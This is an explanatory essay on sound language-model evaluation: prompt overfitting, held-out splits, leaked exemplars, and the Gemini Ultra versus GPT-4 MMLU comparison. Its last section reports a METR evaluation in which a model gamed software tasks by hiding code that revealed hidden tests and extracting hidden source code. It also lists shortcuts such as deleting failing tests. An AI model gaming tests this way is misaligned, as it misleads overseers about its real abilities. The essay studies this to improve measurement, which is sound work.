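Held-out questions can show which prompt is better, but the user may not have any. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) pointed out that researchers presented models as able to learn a task from a handful of examples while using many more to choose the prompt. They called this tuned few-shot learning. In true few-shot learning, researchers must choose the prompt using only the same handful of examples they include in it.

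The researchers tested nine models, from a small version of GPT-2 to the largest GPT-3, on 41 kinds of factual question, such as where a person was born. Each kind had about 12 candidate prompts and five solved examples. They chose among the prompts in two ways. In cross-validation, the model predicted the answer to each example after seeing the other four, and the tester picked the prompt under which the model gave the correct answers the highest probability. The other method scored the model on each example after showing it only the earlier ones.

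Prompts chosen by either method scored an average of 5 to 7 points below the best prompt. They beat a random choice but closed only 20 to 40% of the gap between the average prompt and the best one. For most of the models, cross-validation beat the average prompt only about 56% of the time. With the largest GPT-3, it found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for guessing. Using up to 40 examples did not clearly help the models that Perez and colleagues tested this way.

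Some of the 5 to 7 points may be due to the luck described above. The researchers estimated each prompt's accuracy on 120 test questions and apparently used the same estimates to pick the best prompt and to report its score. But luck is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the best prompts for one model also tended to work well for models of similar size.

Choosing training settings caused the same problem. ADAPET, a system that fine-tunes a model on 32 examples, averaged 77.2 on the SuperGLUE language tests with the best settings and 73.0 with settings chosen by cross-validation. The average over all settings was 73.9, so cross-validation did no better than picking settings at random. An older system, iPET, had scored 76.8. ADAPET's apparent improvement over iPET therefore depended on extra examples, although Perez and colleagues doubt that the developers of earlier systems had used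 none.

These models are old, and prompt wording seems to matter less for many newer ones, so the gap may now be smaller. But a score achieved by tuning a prompt on 1,000 labelled questions is still a poor forecast of the results a small office will get if it has five labelled examples and no way to tell which of its prompts is best.

Perez and colleagues recommend counting every example that influenced any decision, listing all the prompts considered, and reporting how many times the final test was run, which should ideally be once. They also warn against copying settings that someone else tuned on the same benchmark. For example, a published GPQA prompt may have been chosen after fifty attempts on that benchmark, and a tester who uses it would benefit from those attempts even without trying any other prompt.

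### Separate questions, full records and margins of error

The usual remedy for lucky prompts is to score the chosen prompt on separate questions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls failure to do this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends dividing the questions into three sets with no overlap:

| Set | Suggested size | Use |
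|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | A few questions, such as 2 to 5 | Trying things by hand and reading the model's answers |
| Tuning | 70 to 80% of the questions | Comparing prompts and settings |
| Evaluation | 20 to 30% | The reported score, after all tuning has ended |

In the example with 200 questions, a tester might explore with five, tune on 145 and evaluate on 50. The tester didn't use those 50 to choose the prompt, so the prompt's score on them will average 60%. However, a score on 50 questions has a standard error of 6.9 points, while the best-of-ten score is typically off by about 5.7 points if the errors are independent. The held-out score would therefore often be further from the true 60%.

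The held-out score is still more useful, because it can be too high or too low and the tester can calculate the likely size of the error. The best-of-ten score is almost always too high, by an amount that depends on how the errors overlap. A more even split also helps, since 100 evaluation questions would reduce the standard error to 4.9 points. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the number of questions in a set matters more than its share of the total.

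An evaluation set works only if the tester stops tuning after seeing the result. If a tester rewords a prompt because of its score on the 50 questions and then tests it on them again, the evaluation set has become a second tuning set. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses the term "adaptive overfitting" for the same process across a whole field, where developers repeatedly test and adjust their systems on a public benchmark. The benchmark's questions then influence the systems even if nobody trains on them.

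The Network also recommends that testers record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why they chose the final one. This log is useful even when the tester did not split the questions. A reader who knows that 65% was the best of ten scores on the same 200 questions can tell that up to five points may be luck. Without the log, the reader can't tell whether the tester tried one prompt or a hundred. The guidance also recommends preregistration, in which testers agree on their experiments and draft the form of the report before they start testing the model. This gives them less freedom to choose the analysis that produces the best number.

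NIST is drafting similar guidance, AI 800-2, and invited comments on it until the end of March 2026 (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). The draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. It recommends giving confidence intervals or standard errors and limiting claims to what the benchmark covers, according to Smith (2026) in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*.

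A margin of error can leave out the effect of the prompt. Princeton University's comment on the draft quotes the draft's warning that a statistical analysis may not account for variation in prompt format. Suppose a model scores 60% with one prompt, give or take 3.5 points. That margin covers the chance variation from using a sample of 200 questions, but another reasonable prompt might give 52%. A tester can show the effect of the prompt by choosing several prompts in advance, scoring the model with each, and reporting the spread along with the average.

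Many published results still lack even the ordinary margin of error. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes the usual practice as reporting the highest number without a systematic account of uncertainty. It also shows why testers might limit their testing. Running 200 tasks of 1,000 questions each five times takes a million model calls, and trying ten prompts on all of it would take ten million.

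### Exemplars and hints that contain answers

Splitting the questions into two sets protects against luck only if the sets are separate, and benchmarks often contain near copies of the same question. If an exemplar asks which energy difference would separate two quantum states with lifetimes of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds, and a test question asks the same thing in other words, the model can copy the exemplar's answer without doing any physics.

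If a share $d$ of the test questions have a near copy among the exemplars, and the model copies perfectly, a true accuracy of $A$ becomes

$$\text{measured accuracy} = A + d(1-A)$$

With $A$ at 60% and $d$ at 10%, the score is 64%. The error is larger for weak models, since a model with a true accuracy of 20% would score 28%. Leaked answers therefore make the gap between weak and strong models look smaller.

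With a fixed set of eight exemplars, only a few test questions can have a near copy in the prompt. The risk is greater when a program searches a large pool for the exemplars most similar to each question. If the pool contains a near copy, the program is likely to find it and place it directly before the question. Many-shot prompts carry a similar risk because they hold hundreds of exemplars.

Hints can leak answers more gradually. For example, a tester notices that the model chose the wrong energy difference and adds "Remember that short-lived states have uncertain energies" to the prompt. The model then gets that question right. After twenty such corrections, the prompt is partly a summary of the answer key. A hint like this may also help on new physics questions, which would make it a real improvement. Testing it on the evaluation set will show whether it does or whether it helped only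 on the questions that inspired it. Personas written after reading the question need the same check.

Training data that overlaps with a benchmark can also inflate scores, and Google measured one case in *Gemini* (2023), the report on its first Gemini models. The benchmark was HellaSwag, a set of multiple-choice questions about how an everyday situation continues. Google reported a score of 87.8% for Gemini Ultra with ten exemplars. After a hundred more training steps on web pages that matched the benchmark's practice questions, the model scored 96.0% on the separate validation questions with one exemplar.

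GPT-4 scored 92.3% with one exemplar in Google's test, and OpenAI had reported 95.3% with ten. A small amount of extra training therefore moved Ultra from below GPT-4 to above it. The exact gain is uncertain because the number of exemplars differed. The web pages matched practice questions, so Ultra may have learned their style more than any answers. Google published the lower score. It withheld results on some other benchmarks, including LAMBADA, after finding problems with leaked data.

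These figures come from training, so they don't show how much test content leaks through exemplars. A tester can measure that by searching the exemplars for near copies of test questions and scoring the affected questions separately. If the model gets 95% of those right and 60% of the others, the 60% is the better estimate. Another check is to use new exemplars written by someone who has never seen the test.

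Keeping the test private prevents some leaks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends keeping test sets private and regularly introducing new questions. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* runs submitted models on data that their developers can't see, starting with tasks in quantum dots, genomics and video. Privacy doesn't help if the tester who holds the questions also writes the hints, or if the procedure uses the answer key to decide which answers the model should revise.

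### Gemini Ultra and GPT-4 on MMLU

A comparison can mislead even when neither model has seen the answers. In December 2023 Google announced that Gemini Ultra was the first model to beat human experts on MMLU. Ultra scored 90.0%, compared with 89.8% for the experts and 86.4% for the best earlier model, GPT-4. But the two models' scores came from different prompting methods. GPT-4's 86.4% was a result with five exemplars, and Ultra's 90.0% came from a method that Google had developed:

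1. The model answers the question 32 times, writing a chain of thought each time.
2. If enough of the 32 answers agree, the most common one becomes the final answer.
3. If too few agree, the program discards them all and uses the answer that the model considers most probable without a chain of thought.

Google used validation questions to set the required level of agreement separately for each model. If the level were 60%, for example, 24 of 32 votes for option B would make B the final answer. With only 12 votes for B, the model's immediate answer would be used instead, even if it was C.

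*Gemini* also contains GPT-4's score with this method and both models' scores with simpler ones:

| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five exemplars | 83.7% | 86.4% | GPT-4 by 2.7 points |
| Most probable answer, no chain of thought | 84.0% | 84.2% | GPT-4 by 0.2 |
| Vote over 32 chains of thought | 85.0% | 87.3% | GPT-4 by 2.3 |
| Vote if enough answers agree, otherwise the most probable answer | 90.0% | 87.3% | Ultra by 2.7 |

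GPT-4 led under three of the four methods, though one lead is too small to matter. Chance is unlikely to explain the other gaps, because MMLU has about 14,000 test questions and the standard error is therefore roughly 0.3 points.

The last step of Google's method, falling back on the immediate answer, cut Ultra's error rate from 15% with voting alone to 10%. Ultra's immediate answers must often have been right where its written reasoning was inconsistent. GPT-4 gained nothing from this step, perhaps because its votes and immediate answers tended to be wrong on the same questions.

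Google disclosed all of this, and comparing both models under the new method was fairer than the headline comparison. But Google had developed that method while working on its own model, and *Gemini* doesn't describe a similar search for a method that suited GPT-4. The figures support the claim that Ultra could reach 90% with 32 reasoned attempts and a fallback answer for each question, but not the claim that it was better than GPT-4 under ordinary use.

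The same table of results has other uneven comparisons. Gemini Pro, a smaller model, scored 79.1% on MMLU with eight chains of thought, nine points above GPT-3.5's 70% with five exemplars. With five exemplars, Pro scored 71.8%, a lead of less than two points. On GSM8K, Ultra's 94.4% came from a vote over 32 answers. The paper's text attributes GPT-4's 92% to the same technique, but the table attributes it to fine-tuning and a prompt with five worked solutions.

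### One prompt for all models or the best for each

The Network wants testers to mark all models' answers by the same criteria, because otherwise a difference in scores could come from the marking. Whether testers should also give every model the same prompt depends, in its view, on the purpose of the test. If a prompt suits one model badly, testers learn little from the result about what that model could do with a better one.

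Invented scores for two models under three prompts show what is at stake:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 74% | 81% | 75% | 81% |
| Model B | 76% | 77% | 78% | 77% | 78% |

Model B leads by six points with prompt 1, but model A leads by three with prompt 3, so a tester who used only one of these prompts could report either model as the better one. Model A suits a company that can find prompt 3 and use it every time. If staff will type whatever comes to mind, model B is the better choice.

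Whoever writes a shared prompt will usually try it out on some model. Perez and colleagues found that the prompt that worked best for one model did reasonably well on another if the two were of similar size. A shared prompt refined on one developer's model may therefore favour that model and others like it.

When testers choose the best prompt for each model, the model that gets more tuning scores higher, so a fair comparison needs equal tuning effort. The Network does not state this rule explicitly, but it asks for records detailed enough for others to judge whether the test was fair to the model. NIST's draft, as Princeton University describes it, lists both comparability and performance optimisation among its principles for test design, so testers have to balance the two.

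Equal prompting effort is hard to define. Trying ten prompts on each model is a simple rule, but it favours a model whose developer wrote all ten. Spending equal hours on each model favours the one the tester knows better. Allowing each model the same number of tokens may favour one that writes briefly. One workable approach is to collect prompts from both developers and an outsider, try them all on both models with the same tuning questions, and then score each model's best prompt on the same evaluation questions.

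The tester can then publish each model's scores under both a shared prompt and its own best prompt. If the same model leads in both, the choice of standard doesn't affect which model ranks first. If the leader changes, as it did with Gemini Ultra and GPT-4, a single ranking would omit that change, which is the most useful part of the result. Publishing both requires more runs, but most of the extra runs are on the tuning questions, where the tester can drop weak prompts early.

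### Scores that include cheating

Even with careful prompting and equal effort, a score can overstate a model's ability if it counts answers the model got by breaking the rules. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, which is the length of task the model completes half the time.

METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The estimate depended heavily on what to do with those runs:

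| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at long tasks, of which 30 succeed honestly, 40 fail and 30 involve cheating. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 43% if the tester leaves those runs out and 60% if cheating counts as success. Only the last figure is above 50%, which puts the estimated horizon beyond these tasks, where the tester has little or no data. A moderate change in the success rate can therefore change the estimate by a very large number of hours.

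None of the three ways of scoring cheating shows what the model could have done without it. Counting cheating as failure is probably too harsh, because the model might have solved some of those tasks legitimately. Excluding the runs with cheating assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on the rest, which is too generous if it cheats mainly when it is stuck. Excluding them also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most, which is why the interval is so wide. Counting cheating as success measures how well the model can beat the test. Even counting cheating as failure can be too generous if some cheating goes undetected.

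METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measure of the model's capabilities. Under the strictest treatment, GPT-5.6 Sol was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR concluded that the model's software and research skills were not far beyond those of the best existing models, but it based this conclusion on OpenAI's other test results and the long-term trend. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

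METR thinks that the agent software's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. An instruction such as "Pass the tests by any means" might raise the score by encouraging shortcuts, and a tester who saw only the total would conclude that the prompt had brought out more skill. Comparisons of prompts on tasks where models can cheat should report honest successes and cheating separately for each prompt.

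The Network lists other shortcuts, including searching for the benchmark's answers online, removing tests that fail and finding solution files left in the test environment. It recommends isolating the environment and cutting off internet access unless the task needs it. Smith reports that NIST's draft also treats internet access as an especially important choice. When there are many runs, the Network suggests having a language model scan the transcripts for cheating and having people check a sample of its verdicts.

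Testers who find cheating can close the loophole and rerun the affected attempts with an instruction that names the forbidden shortcut. In the example with 100 attempts, if the model succeeds honestly in 10 of the 30 it repeats, its success rate is 40%. That figure no longer depends on how the tester counts the cheating.
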